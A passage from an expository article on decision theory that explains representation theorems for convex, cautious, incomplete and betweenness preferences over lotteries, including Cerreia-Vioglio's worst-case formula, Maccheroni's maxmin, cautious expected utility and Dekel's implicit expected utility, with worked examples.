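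The proof also uses continuity. Suppose an agent sorts lotteries over three outcomes into good and bad and is indifferent within each class. A lottery is good if the chance of x₃ is above 1/3, or if it is exactly 1/3 and the chance of x₁ is below 1/3. The good lotteries form a convex region, so the preference is convex. Now let p give x₃ with probability 1/3, x₁ with probability 1/2 and x₂ otherwise. This p is bad, but every straight line through it either cuts into the good region or runs along its edge and meets good lotteries there. At any prices, then, the income that buys p also buys a good lottery, so the formula wrongly counts p as good. The proof needs only that, for any upper contour set and any p outside it, some h puts p strictly below the whole set. This property is called even quasi-concavity, and *Conditionally Evenly Convex Sets and Evenly Quasi-Convex Maps* (Frittelli and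 Maggis, 2012) describes it as the weakest condition that gives a complete duality of this kind.

The theorem holds in the same form for countably many outcomes. For larger sets of outcomes, Cerreia-Vioglio has to assume directly that upper contour sets are closed, and that some countable list of lotteries contains, for every lottery, one at least as good and one at least as bad.

### The formula in the running example

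The lottery ½a + ½b has an expected utility of 0.5 under both u and v. U*(0.5, u) is the highest score among lotteries with an expected utility of at most 0.5 under u. None of these lotteries can score above 0.5, because a lottery's score is never higher than its expected utility under u. An even chance of c and w scores 0.5, so U*(0.5, u) = 0.5. By the same argument, U*(0.5, v) = 0.5.

The table also includes two other utility functions, one that gives high utility to both a and b and one that ranks the outcomes in reverse order. Each entry in the last three columns is U*(E_h p, h) for the lottery p at the top of that column.

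| h | Utilities of w, a, b, c | a | b | ½a + ½b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0, 0.8, 0.2, 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| v | 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Generous | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Backwards | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest over all h | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The backwards function is absurd but harmless. It gives c the lowest value of any outcome, so c satisfies any upper limit on expected value that a lottery satisfies, and U* is 1. The functions that matter are u, v and their mixtures.

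If the preference is expected utility, the same h is the least favourable for every lottery. Suppose the agent uses only u, so ½a + ½b is worth 0.5. Then U*(t, u) = t for t between 0 and 1. The mixture's expected utility under v is also 0.5, but the best lottery with expected utility of at most 0.5 under v gives a 62.5% chance of a and a 37.5% chance of c, which is worth 0.875 to this agent. No h can give less than 0.5, so u gives the minimum, as it does for every lottery. Cerreia-Vioglio gives a simpler U for this case, which equals t when h is the agent's own utility function and +∞ for any other h. The infimum is then E_u p, its only finite term.

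So a preference can have more than one U, as the running example does. One choice is U*. Another sets U(t, h) = t when h is u, v or a mixture of them, and +∞ for every other h. At the generous function, U*(0.8, h) is 0.8 and the other is +∞, but both versions give every lottery the same value. Cerreia-Vioglio calls U "essentially unique" in a narrower sense. Expected utility can still be computed when the "probabilities" are negative or don't add up to one, so the formula also assigns values to such fictitious lotteries. Two versions of U that meet the regularity conditions must be identical if they give the same values to all lotteries, real and fictitious. The two versions above give different values to the fictitious lottery in which c has "probability" 1.5 and w has −0.5. U* gives −∞ and the other gives 1.5. U also depends on the scale chosen for V, and replacing V by its cube replaces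 U* by its cube.

### How little structure this is

According to the theorem, an agent with a convex preference behaves as if they valued each lottery at its least favourable distorted expected utility. The h that sets this value can differ between lotteries, so the agent's choices need not all follow from one utility function.

Nor do the different utility functions share a scale. Take the product rule V(p) = E_u p × E_v p, a kind of convex preference that Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) also use as an example in *Deliberately Stochastic*. Let h be the mixture λu + (1−λ)v, with λ strictly between 0 and 1, and set

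U(t, h) = t² / (4λ(1−λ)),

with +∞ for every other h. The infimum over λ is exactly the product, because the square of λx + (1−λ)y is never below 4λ(1−λ)xy, and some λ makes them equal. For ½a + ½b the least favourable λ is ½, which gives 0.25. For a it is 0.2, which gives 0.16. An expected utility of 0.5 counts as 0.25 when λ is ½ but as 0.39 when λ is 0.2, so the agent can't simply compare expected utilities across the different functions and pick the lowest. The distortion disappears only under further axioms.

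Convexity also doesn't require the agent to prefer better outcomes. If the agent does respect first-order stochastic dominance, Cerreia-Vioglio shows that the infimum can be restricted to utility functions that increase with the quality of the outcome. If the agent also dislikes mean-preserving spreads of money, the infimum can be restricted to utility functions that are both increasing and concave.

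For lotteries over money, U* can measure risk aversion. Suppose V(p) is the certainty equivalent of p. Then U*(t, h) is the highest certainty equivalent available at prices h with income t. One agent is more risk averse than another (has a lower or equal certainty equivalent for every lottery) exactly when the first agent's U* is lower or equal everywhere. If the first agent's certainty equivalents are all lower or equal, so is the highest one available at any prices and income. Conversely, V(p) is the infimum of U*(t, h) over h, with t set to the price of p at h, so if U* is lower or equal everywhere, so is V.

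### Doubts that could explain the formula

Cerreia-Vioglio suggests three kinds of doubt that might lead someone to behave like this. One is doubt about what the outcomes are worth, as in the running example. An environmental policy may have predictable physical results whose economic value is unclear. A cautious agent who chooses a for sure focuses on the possibility that a is the bad outcome. A coin flip could also give the bad outcome, but the agent was already expecting that, and the flip adds a chance of the good one.

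Another is doubt about future tastes. The agent chooses a menu of lotteries now and picks a lottery from it later. Cerreia-Vioglio assumes that a larger menu is never worse, and that adding options from a menu that is no better does not improve a menu. With convexity and continuity, these assumptions make a menu worth as much as its best lottery. If the menu is convex, its value can also be computed by finding the highest distorted expected utility available in the menu for each h, then taking the lowest of these values. Each h can then be read as a taste that the agent might turn out to have.

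This reading looks less natural in the running example. The menu of all mixtures of a and b is worth 0.5 because its best member is the even mixture. If the agent were sure to end up with taste u or taste v, and to learn which before choosing, they would take a in one case and b in the other and get 0.8 either way. The formula gives 0.5 only because the possible tastes include one halfway between u and v, which values both a and b at 0.5. The menu that contains just a and b is worth even less, 0.2, although someone who expected to learn their taste would want to keep both options. For this reason, earlier models of uncertain tastes, by Kreps and by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, drop the assumption that a menu is only as good as its best member. Cerreia-Vioglio replies that the agent's ranking of lotteries may already take the uncertainty into account. That seems fair, but then the h's describe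 the agent's caution today more than they predict what the agent will want.

Someone may be sure that more money is better but unsure how concave their utility function is, and may therefore value a lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent across several candidate utility functions. In that case U converts the expected utility under each candidate into dollars and equals +∞ for every other utility function, which excludes the others from the minimum.

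This last reading has a general version. For any convex preference, take the pairs where the agent ranks p at least as high as q and still does after mixing both with any third lottery in any proportion. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) calls these comparisons the preference's linear core. The core satisfies independence but usually leaves many pairs unranked. In the running example, p is above q in the core exactly when p has at least as much expected utility under both u and v, so the core doesn't rank a against a 30% chance of c. Cerreia-Vioglio proved that if upper and lower contour sets are closed, the infimum can be taken over just the utility functions that describe the core. Any such preference can therefore be read as that of an agent who is confident about the core and settles everything else cautiously.

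### Why pessimism is an interpretation

The theorem is about choices, and its proof constructs U* from the agent's ranking without assuming anything about how the agent arrived at it. The agent who multiplies two expected utilities, for example, need not have any worst case in mind. Cerreia-Vioglio nonetheless concludes that convex preferences reveal pessimism, and borrows a phrase from Fabio Maccheroni, in whose earlier model "the most pessimist of [his] selves gets the upper hand". Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva are more careful, and write that the agent acts "as if" unsure how to evaluate a lottery.

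We learn little about a preference from the worst-case form alone. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) shows that every preference over monetary lotteries that satisfies two mild conditions, monotonicity and solvability, has a "cautious" representation as the worst case over some set of preferences. That set can always be the one containing only the preference itself. Cerreia-Vioglio's theorem is informative because every preference in its set ranks lotteries by an expected utility.

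Rank-dependent utility provides the clearest counterexample. Take the risk-seeking agent with w(G) = √G and u(x) = x, whose preference is convex because w is concave. For any G,

√G = the minimum over k > 0 of kG + 1/(4k).

Replacing each distorted probability in the rank-dependent formula with such a straight line turns the formula into an expected utility plus a constant. The agent's value for a lottery is the lowest of these over all choices of the slopes k, so it has the form the theorem requires. But even this lowest value is never below the expected payoff, because √G is at least G. The agent turns down a sure 2.8 for an even chance of 4 or nothing, so it would be odd to call them a pessimist.

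This agent has no doubts about utilities, since they value money at face value. The many utility functions in the formula come only from the straight lines that touch the curve √G. So saying that the agent is optimistic about probabilities, while the theorem concerns pessimism about utilities, is not a good defense of the pessimistic reading.

The reverse mismatch also occurs. Economists call agents with a convex w pessimists, but these agents are mixture averse. Applying the theorem to the reversed ranking then represents their preferences by the most favourable distorted expected utility.

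Some explanations of convexity don't involve doubt. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) adjusts expected utility for a lottery's complexity, using a parameter λ that is positive for agents who dislike complexity. These agents also dislike randomising. When λ is zero or negative, the adjustment is concave in the probabilities and the agent likes to randomise.

Even where convexity expresses caution, that caution isn't the same as risk aversion. Quah and Tang tested individual choices from a recent experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. Convexity added no restriction for preferences that respect first-order stochastic dominance, but it did for preferences that also respect second-order dominance, which amounts to risk aversion. Some choices that fit risk-averse preferences therefore don't fit preferences that are both risk averse and convex.

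## When is a convex preference a worst case over several expected utilities?

The general formula for a convex preference, V(p) = inf over h of U(E_h p, h), applies a distortion U to each expected utility. The agent in the running example uses no distortion and values a lottery p at the lower of E_u p and E_v p. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, found conditions under which convex preferences take this simpler form. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues later found a different condition, under which the agent converts each expected utility into a sure amount of money and values the lottery at the smallest of these.

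### Mixing with the best outcome

Maccheroni's conditions, as Cerreia-Vioglio restates them, are these:

- The preference is complete, transitive and convex.
- For every lottery q, the set of lotteries at least as good as q is closed, and so is the set of lotteries at most as good as q.
- Some outcome c is at least as good as every lottery.
- Best-outcome independence holds. For any lotteries p and q and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p is strictly better than q exactly when αp + (1−α)c is strictly better than αq + (1−α)c.

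Given a best outcome, a preference meets the other conditions if and only if there is a closed, convex set W of utility functions, all of which give c the value 1, such that the agent ranks lotteries by

V(p) = the minimum, over h in W, of E_h p.

(If no h in W attains the minimum, V(p) is the infimum.) The last condition is the usual independence axiom, but required only when the third lottery gives c for sure.

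The running example meets it because u and v both give c the value 1. Mixing any lottery p with c at weight 1−α changes its score from V(p) to αV(p) + 1−α, which preserves every ranking. For instance, a ties with a 20% chance of c, and both score 0.6 after an even mixture with c. Mixing with b can change a ranking because the agent's doubts about b offset its doubts about a, whereas the agent has no doubts about c that could do the same.

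The product rule, E_u p × E_v p, is convex but fails the condition. It assigns a the value 0.16, the same as a 40% chance of c. Mixing each lottery evenly with c gives values of 0.54 and 0.49, so the two are no longer tied. Therefore, no undistorted minimum of this kind can represent the preference.

Even a minimum of expected utilities can fail Maccheroni's condition on mixtures with the best outcome if the utility functions give that outcome different values. In the earlier example with $0, $50 and $100, the two functions gave $100 the values 1 and 1.2. The sure $50 tied with an even chance of $0 and $100, but mixing each evenly with $100 gives scores of 0.85 and 0.75, respectively. Maccheroni's theorem therefore covers only minima in which the functions give the best outcome the same value.

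### Why the distortion disappears

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and let w be the worst. By convexity, every lottery is at least as good as w. If w is as good as c, the agent is indifferent among all lotteries and there is nothing to prove, so suppose c is strictly better than w.

A yardstick lottery gives c with some probability and w otherwise. By convexity, raising the probability of c never makes a yardstick lottery worse. It always makes it strictly better, because if one step towards c left the agent indifferent, best-outcome independence would make the agent indifferent to every further step of the same proportion, and by continuity w would tie with c, although c is strictly better. Each lottery p therefore ties with exactly one yardstick lottery. Let V(p) be the probability of c in that yardstick lottery.

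Mixing p and its yardstick with c in the same proportions preserves the indifference between them, so V(αp + (1−α)c) = αV(p) + 1−α. The shortfall from 1 is therefore α(1−V(p)), which shrinks in proportion to the weight on p.

This proportionality turns quasi-concavity into concavity. Let p and q have shortfalls s and t, with s ≥ t > 0, and let m = λp + (1−λ)q. Mix p with c until its shortfall has fallen to t:

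p′ = (t/s)p + (1 − t/s)c.

Since p′ and q tie, convexity implies that every mixture of them has a shortfall of at most t. One of these mixtures contains p and q in the same ratio as m, so it equals km + (1−k)c, where k = t / (λs + (1−λ)t). Its shortfall is k times that of m, so the shortfall of m is at most t/k = λs + (1−λ)t, the weighted average of the shortfalls of p and q. Therefore V is concave. A limiting argument covers the case t = 0.

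A continuous concave function is the lower envelope of the planes that lie above it, and a plane over the space of lotteries is an expected utility. Because V is linear along every segment that ends at c, we need only the planes that equal 1 at c, and these are the utility functions in W. The product rule is not linear along these segments, which is why its formula needed the distortion.

Risk limits in finance can produce a similar worst-case rule. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (Andrieu, De Lara and Seck, 2009) studies an investor who maximises expected return subject to a cap on risk. The cap can be replaced with a penalty, so that an investment scores its expected return minus λ times the amount by which its risk exceeds the cap, and the investor uses the lowest score over all λ ≥ 0. If the investment stays within the cap, the lowest score is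 its expected return, at λ = 0. If its risk exceeds the cap, the score falls without limit as λ grows, so the investor avoids it.

When the risk measure is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, each λ corresponds to a utility function of money that is steeper below a reference level than above it. For an investor who splits money between a safe asset and a French stock index, Andrieu and colleagues calculated that the slope below the reference level is 6.6 times the slope above it when the cap is on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and 22 times when it is on the worst 1%. The median ratio in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments was 2.25. This matches Maccheroni's theorem only loosely, because the investor also chooses the reference level and the utility functions don't agree on a best outcome.

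### Negative Certainty Independence

Maccheroni's agent is cautious even about sure outcomes, so getting outcome a for sure has a value of only 0.2. This caution makes sense if the outcome is an environmental policy of unclear value, but less sense for money. Someone may be unsure how much risk to accept without doubting that $3,000 is worth $3,000.

Many people do seem to treat sure amounts differently. In a 1979 experiment that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take as their main case, Kahneman and Tversky offered 95 people a choice between A and B, and another between C and D:

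- A: $3,000 for sure. B: an 80% chance of $4,000.
- C: a 25% chance of $3,000. D: a 20% chance of $4,000.

Of these people, 80% chose A over B, 65% chose D over C, and more than half chose both A and D. But C is a mixture of A with $0, with weight 0.25 on A, and D is the same mixture of B with $0, so independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. The pattern is a version of Maurice Allais's paradox, and Kahneman and Tversky called the extra appeal of the sure option the certainty effect.

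David Dillenberger proposed an axiom in 2010 that allows this violation of independence and forbids the opposite one. Negative Certainty Independence requires that, for any lotteries p and q, any sure amount x and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

if p is at least as good as x, then λp + (1−λ)q is at least as good as λx + (1−λ)q.

Someone who prefers p to x when x is certain must keep that preference after mixing has made x uncertain. Someone who chooses B over A must therefore choose D over C, but someone who chooses A over B may choose either C or D.

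The axiom implies convexity in two steps. Suppose p and q tie, and let x be their common certainty equivalent.

1. Since p is at least as good as x, mixing both with q shows that λp + (1−λ)q is at least as good as λx + (1−λ)q.
2. Since q is at least as good as x, mixing both with x shows that λx + (1−λ)q is at least as good as λx + (1−λ)x, which is x.

So λp + (1−λ)q is at least as good as x, and therefore as good as p and q.

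The axiom also makes the agent indifferent to mixing a lottery p with its certainty equivalent x. If we mix both p and x with x, the axiom implies that the mixture of p and x is at least as good as x. If we mix both with p, it implies that p is at least as good as the mixture. In the triangle, the indifference curve through the corner for a sure x₂ must therefore be straight. It must also be at least as steep as every other curve, so the agent is most averse to risk when the alternative is a sure amount.

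Many convex preferences fail this test. For example, the risk-seeking rank-dependent agent with w(G) = √G sometimes strictly gains from mixing a lottery with its certainty equivalent. Dillenberger proved that expected utility is the only rank-dependent utility that satisfies the axiom. The running example also fails if we apply the axiom to its outcomes, because b is as good as a but worse than a mixture of a and b.

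### The smallest certainty equivalent

For lotteries over an interval of money, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that a complete, transitive and continuous preference for more money over less satisfies Negative Certainty Independence if and only if it has a continuous representation

V(p) = inf over v in W of c(p, v),

where W is a set of strictly increasing utility functions and c(p, v) is the certainty equivalent of p under v, meaning the sure amount x with v(x) = E_v p. They call this cautious expected utility.

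Such an agent obeys the axiom. Caution does not affect the value of a sure amount x, because every v in W gives x the certainty equivalent x. Therefore, if p is at least as good as x, every v gives p at least the expected utility of x. Mixing both with q preserves that inequality under every v. So each v gives λp + (1−λ)q a certainty equivalent at least as high as that of λx + (1−λ)q, and the lowest certainty equivalent is also at least as high.

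Two utility functions are enough to produce the Allais pattern. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use u₁(x) = −exp(−0.0002x) and u₂(x) = x^0.8. These give the following certainty equivalents in dollars.

| | Under u₁ | Under u₂ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B: 80% chance of $4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| C: 25% chance of $3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
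| D: 20% chance of $4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

An agent using only u₁ would choose A and C, and one using only u₂ would choose B and D. Both pairs are consistent with expected utility. The cautious agent evaluates B with u₁ and both C and D with u₂, and so chooses A and D.

The Allais pattern requires that neither function be more risk averse than the other at all amounts. If W contained only power functions x^α, with α between 0 and 1, the one with the lowest α would always give the lowest certainty equivalent, so the agent would maximise expected utility. In the example, u₂ is more risk averse below $1,000 and u₁ above. When all the prizes are below $1,000, u₂ always gives the lowest certainty equivalent and the pattern disappears.

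This favours the model, because several experiments have found the pattern less often when the stakes are small. Under rank-dependent utility, if the pattern occurs in one range of prizes, some lotteries will produce it in every other range. Several studies have also found fewer violations of independence when neither option is certain, which the cautious model can accommodate. The evidence for Negative Certainty Independence is less direct. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they knew of no experiment that had tested the axiom itself.

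Caution in this sense is compatible with any attitude to risk. The set W can contain superfluous functions, such as a more convex version of a function already in it, but there is a smallest set that represents the preference, up to mixtures and limits of its members. The agent is strongly risk averse exactly when every function in that smallest set is concave, and risk seeking when all are convex. An agent with several convex functions could like risk and still show the certainty effect.

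Cautious expected utility and Maccheroni's minimum are different classes of convex preference, though both include expected utility. The running example belongs to Maccheroni's class but violates Negative Certainty Independence. Conversely, the agent with u₁ and u₂ violates best-outcome independence when $4,000 is the best prize. This agent is indifferent between D and a sure $535, but an even mixture of D and $4,000 has a certainty equivalent of $2,005, while an even mixture of $535 and $4,000 has a certainty equivalent of $1,973.

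### Preferences that leave some pairs unranked

Both models describe an agent who ranks every pair of lotteries. But if the agent really is unsure which utility function is right, it may be more natural to leave some pairs unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, dropped completeness and kept the other axioms of expected utility: every lottery is at least as good as itself, and the preference is transitive, continuous and satisfies independence. They obtained a set W of utility functions such that

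p is at least as good as q exactly when E_u p ≥ E_u q for every u in W.

The agent ranks two lotteries only if all the utility functions rank them the same way. With u and v from the running example, the agent prefers c to a but does not rank a and b.

The proof is geometric, and *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) sets out the geometry in a setting that also allows unknown probabilities. The difference p − q lists the changes in probability that turn q into p. Under independence, the ranking of p and q depends only on this difference. To see why, suppose p′ − q′ = p − q, so that ½p + ½q′ and ½p′ + ½q are the same lottery. If p is at least as good as q, independence implies that ½p + ½q′ is at least as good as ½q + ½q′. Then ½p′ + ½q is also at least as good as ½q′ + ½q, and since both mixtures contain q in equal share, independence implies that p′ is at least as good as q′.

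An incomplete preference therefore amounts to a set of changes that count as improvements. Independence implies that scaling an improvement up or down gives another improvement. Independence and transitivity together imply that the sum of two improvements is an improvement, and continuity implies that the limit of a sequence of improvements is one too. So the improvements form a closed convex cone. Such a cone is an intersection of half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the origin, and each half-space consists of the changes that do not lower expected utility under some function u. W is the set of these functions.

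The upper contour set of r contains the lotteries that one can reach from r by an improvement. It is convex because the cone is convex. Convexity also follows directly from the representation, because if p and q each have at least as much expected utility as r under every u in W, then so does any mixture of them.

This kind of convexity doesn't involve a taste for mixing. The same argument shows that the lower contour sets are convex too. If p and q tie, they have the same expected utility under every u in W, so every mixture of them ties with both. Mixing matters only between lotteries that the agent cannot rank. For example, let r be a 40% chance of c. The agent cannot rank any two of a, b and r, but ½a + ½b has expected utility 0.5 under both u and v, so it beats r. An agent who can flip a coin between a and b therefore has a reason not to choose r, even though neither a nor b is better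 than r.

### Later versions of the unanimity rule

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points to a difficulty in using the unanimity rule to predict choices. Maximising the expected value of one function in W is a natural way to find the lotteries that someone might choose, but that function can give the same expected value to two lotteries that the agent strictly ranks. Let L give a 20% chance of a, a 20% chance of b and a 60% chance of w. Under u, both b and L have expected utility 0.2. Under v, b has 0.8 and L has 0.2. The agent therefore strictly prefers b, but maximising E_u could select L.

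Evren changed the continuity axiom to avoid this. Dubra and colleagues require weak preference to be preserved in the limit, whereas Evren requires a strict preference to survive any sufficiently small change in either lottery, along with a weaker condition on ties. The resulting set of utility functions is compact, and every function in it gives the preferred lottery in a strict preference a strictly higher expected value. If the available lotteries form a convex set, the lotteries that no other available lottery beats are exactly those that maximise the expected value of some function in the set of utility functions. An agent of Evren's type with the functions u, v and their mixtures would leave b and L unranked, because u gives them the same expected value. Upper contour sets remain convex, though they need not be closed.

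Dubra and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds when each lottery has finitely many possible results but the set of outcomes may be infinite. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, proved that it holds if the outcomes can be listed one by one and fails for every larger set.

Dropping transitivity affects convexity more seriously. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) assumed only independence and that every lottery is at least as good as itself. They found that such an agent acts as if it had a collection of groups of utility functions, and finds p at least as good as q exactly when every group contains some function under which p has at least as much expected utility as q. If the preference is also continuous and transitive, each group needs only one function, and the rule reduces to unanimity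 among the functions.

Suppose there is just one group, consisting of u and v. The agent finds p at least as good as q whenever p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under u or under v. This preference is complete, but its upper contour sets are not convex. Under u, a has a higher expected utility than a 60% chance of c, and under v, b does. So a and b are each at least as good as the 60% chance. But ½a + ½b has expected utility 0.5 under both functions, so it is strictly worse than the 60% chance. The pairwise definition of convexity still holds, because it follows from independence. It no longer implies that upper contour sets are convex, because the proof of that equivalence used transitivity, which this preference lacks.

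Hara and colleagues considered agents with complete, continuous preferences that satisfy independence. These agents' strict preferences are transitive, but their indifference need not be. If such an agent is risk averse, diversifying between two assets never makes it worse off, but diversifying among three or more can.

### Filling the gaps with caution

An agent with an incomplete preference may still have to choose between two unranked lotteries. A completion of the preference is a complete ranking that keeps every comparison the agent already makes. The unanimity rule for u and v has many completions. Ranking lotteries by the average of E_u p and E_v p gives expected utility, with 0.5 for a, b and their mixture. Ranking them by the higher of the two gives a mixture-averse preference, and ranking them by the lower gives the convex preference of the running example. Of the three, only the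 last, which fills the gaps cautiously, makes the agent like mixtures.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues made this caution precise for lotteries over money. They start from an incomplete preference that satisfies independence and continuity and always favours more money. A cautious completion of it is a complete and transitive preference that meets three conditions:

- The agent prefers more money to less, and every lottery has a certainty equivalent.
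- The agent keeps every ranking from the incomplete preference.
- If the incomplete preference does not rank p at least as high as the sure amount x, the agent strictly prefers x.

The last condition is the cautious one: when in doubt, the agent takes the sure amount.

There is exactly one such completion. The conditions imply that the agent finds p at least as good as x exactly when the incomplete preference ranks p at least as high as x, that is, when c(p, v) ≥ x for every v in W. The certainty equivalent of p is therefore the lowest of the amounts c(p, v). This determines how the agent ranks any two lotteries, because the better one has the higher certainty equivalent.

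For example, an agent might regard any amount between $3,500 and $4,500 as a fair price for an even chance of $0 or $10,000. A sure $4,000 lies within this range, so the agent can't confidently rank the gamble above it and takes the $4,000. A sure $3,400 is below the range, so the agent takes the gamble. The gamble's certainty equivalent is therefore $3,500.

This argument also proves the harder half of the theorem about cautious expected utility. Begin with a complete preference that satisfies Negative Certainty Independence, and take its linear core, the comparisons that survive mixing with any third lottery. The core satisfies independence, so by the theorem of Dubra and colleagues it is a unanimity rule over some set W of utility functions. Negative Certainty Independence implies that whenever the agent finds a lottery p at least as good as a sure amount x, that comparison belongs to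 the core. So if the core does not rank p at least as high as x, the agent prefers x, which makes the preference the cautious completion of its own core. An observer who sees only choices cannot tell whether the agent started with an incomplete preference and completed it cautiously or had a complete preference from the start.

An agent with larger gaps in its confident rankings is also more averse to risk. If one agent's set W contains another's, the first agent ranks fewer pairs with confidence and takes the minimum over more functions, so its certainty equivalent for any lottery is no higher than the second agent's.

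The running example is also a cautious completion, but lotteries between c and w replace the sure amounts. Both u and v give a value of π to the lottery that pays c with probability π and w otherwise, so the agent has no doubts about the value of these yardstick lotteries. If the agent always takes the yardstick when in doubt between it and some lottery p, then p ties with the yardstick whose π is the lower of E_u p and E_v p. In both models, the agent falls back on something that all the utility functions value equally. For money, that is any sure amount, which explains why only the cautious expected utility agent favours certainty.

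Every other continuous convex preference over finitely many outcomes also completes its linear core cautiously, but convexity alone does not determine how the agent compares the different evaluations. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) applies caution over several utility functions to two further patterns: loss aversion and the endowment effect, in which people demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it.

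The table compares the axioms and representations. Its first four rows concern complete and transitive preferences.

| Axioms | How the agent ranks lotteries | Are upper contour sets convex? | Result due to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convexity, continuity | Lowest distorted expected utility, U(E_h p, h) | Yes | Cerreia-Vioglio |
| Convexity, continuity, a best outcome, best-outcome independence | Lowest expected utility, over functions that agree about the best outcome | Yes | Maccheroni |
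| Negative Certainty Independence, continuity, more money is better | Lowest certainty equivalent | Yes | Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues |
| Independence, continuity | One expected utility | Yes | von Neumann and Morgenstern |
| Independence, transitivity, weak preference survives limits; no completeness | Unanimity over a set of expected utilities | Yes | Dubra and colleagues |
| Independence, transitivity, strict preference survives small changes; no completeness | Unanimity over a compact set of functions that respect every strict preference | Yes | Evren |
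| Independence; no completeness, transitivity or continuity | Support from at least one function in every group | Not always | Hara and colleagues |

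## What follows if mixing never helps and never hurts?

The agent in the running example gains from a coin flip between a and b, and the pessimistic rank-dependent agent loses from a coin flip between two equally good lotteries. An agent whose preference is both convex and mixture averse neither gains nor loses from such coin flips. But this agent need not maximise expected utility, and can make the choices in Allais's paradox.

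### From neutrality to betweenness

If p and q are equally good, convexity and mixture aversion together imply that every mixture of them is equally good too. Betweenness also requires that if p is strictly better than q, any mixture that gives both positive weight is strictly worse than p and strictly better than q.

Convexity, mixture aversion and continuity don't imply the strict part. Suppose an agent prefers higher expected utility up to 0.5 and is indifferent among all lotteries at or above that level. This preference has all three properties. But if the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has 0, the agent is indifferent between getting the best outcome for sure and getting it with a 70% chance and the worst otherwise, even though the second lottery mixes the best outcome with a strictly worse one.

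Monotonicity excludes such agents. It requires that moving probability to a better outcome always makes a lottery strictly better. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, prove that monotonicity, continuity and neutrality between tied lotteries together imply the strict part. Suppose p is strictly better than q, but some mixture m of the two ties with p. By neutrality, every lottery on the segment from m to p ties with p. If p gives the best outcome for sure, this already contradicts monotonicity. Otherwise, mix p with a little of the best outcome to get a better lottery p′. Since p′ is better than p and q is worse, continuity implies that some lottery r on the segment from p′ to q ties with p. By neutrality, so does every mixture of p and r. But a mixture of p and r that is close to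 p differs from some lottery between m and p only in that some of q's weight has moved to the best outcome. By monotonicity, the mixture of p and r is strictly better than that lottery, yet both tie with p, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that no mixture ties with q.

### Straight lines that need not be parallel

In the probability triangle, betweenness makes every indifference curve a straight line. If two lotteries are on the same curve, so is the segment between them, and the strict part of betweenness prevents the curve from being a thick band. With more than three outcomes, the indifference sets are flat slices of the space of lotteries. Convexity and mixture aversion each allow the curves to bend, but in opposite directions.

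Betweenness requires only that the straight indifference lines don't cross inside the triangle. Expected utility also requires them to be parallel, which takes a further axiom. Under betweenness alone, an agent can have steep lines near the top left, where lotteries are good, and flatter ones near the bottom right. Where the lines are steep, the agent accepts a slightly higher chance of the worst outcome only in return for a large increase in the chance of the best.

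### Dekel's implicit expected utility

Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, found the formula for these preferences. Each outcome x has a utility u(x, v) that can depend on a level v between 0 and 1. The value V(p) of a lottery is the one number v that solves

v = the sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x)u(x, v).

The value V(p) of a lottery p satisfies V(p) = Σ p(x)u(x, V(p)), summing over outcomes x. Theorists call this implicit expected utility because V(p) appears on both sides. For each fixed value level v, u(·, v) is a utility function over outcomes, called the local utility at v. It is unique once the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1 at every level. Expected utility is the special case in which the local utility is the same at every level.

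Dekel takes one indifference set, ignores the others, and fills the space with flat sets parallel to it. These are the indifference sets of some expected utility maximiser, whose utility function becomes the local utility for that level. Dekel then repeats the construction for every other indifference set.

Dekel's full proof uses geometric arguments for several kinds of lottery. *A Simple Proof of the Representation Theorem for Betweenness Preferences* (Akita 2024) gives a much shorter proof. For any t strictly between 0 and 1, let m be the yardstick lottery that gives the best outcome with probability t and the worst otherwise.

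1. The lotteries at least as good as m form a convex set, and so do the lotteries strictly worse than m. The two sets do not overlap, so a hyperplane separates them.
2. Every lottery on the hyperplane ties with m. If one were strictly better, it would still be better after mixing with a little of the worst outcome, by continuity, but that mixing would move it to the wrong side. Mixing with the best outcome rules out a strictly worse lottery in the same way.
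3. The hyperplane consists of lotteries with the same expected utility under some utility function. Rescale that function so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has 1. The yardstick m then has expected utility t, so a lottery ties with m exactly when its expected utility under this function is t.
4. Each lottery ties with exactly one yardstick, so exactly one t solves the equation. That t is V(p).

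When there are infinitely many outcomes, the two sets can lack the interior points that the separation theorem requires. Akita therefore separates them within finite-dimensional pieces and shows that these separations agree.

The proof of Cerreia-Vioglio's formula for all convex preferences also uses a separating hyperplane. In that general case, only the better lotteries must form a convex set, so the hyperplane can contain lotteries of different value. When mixing never helps and never hurts, the hyperplane is the indifference set, so the lowest distorted expected utility in the formula is the one that uses the local utility at V(p).

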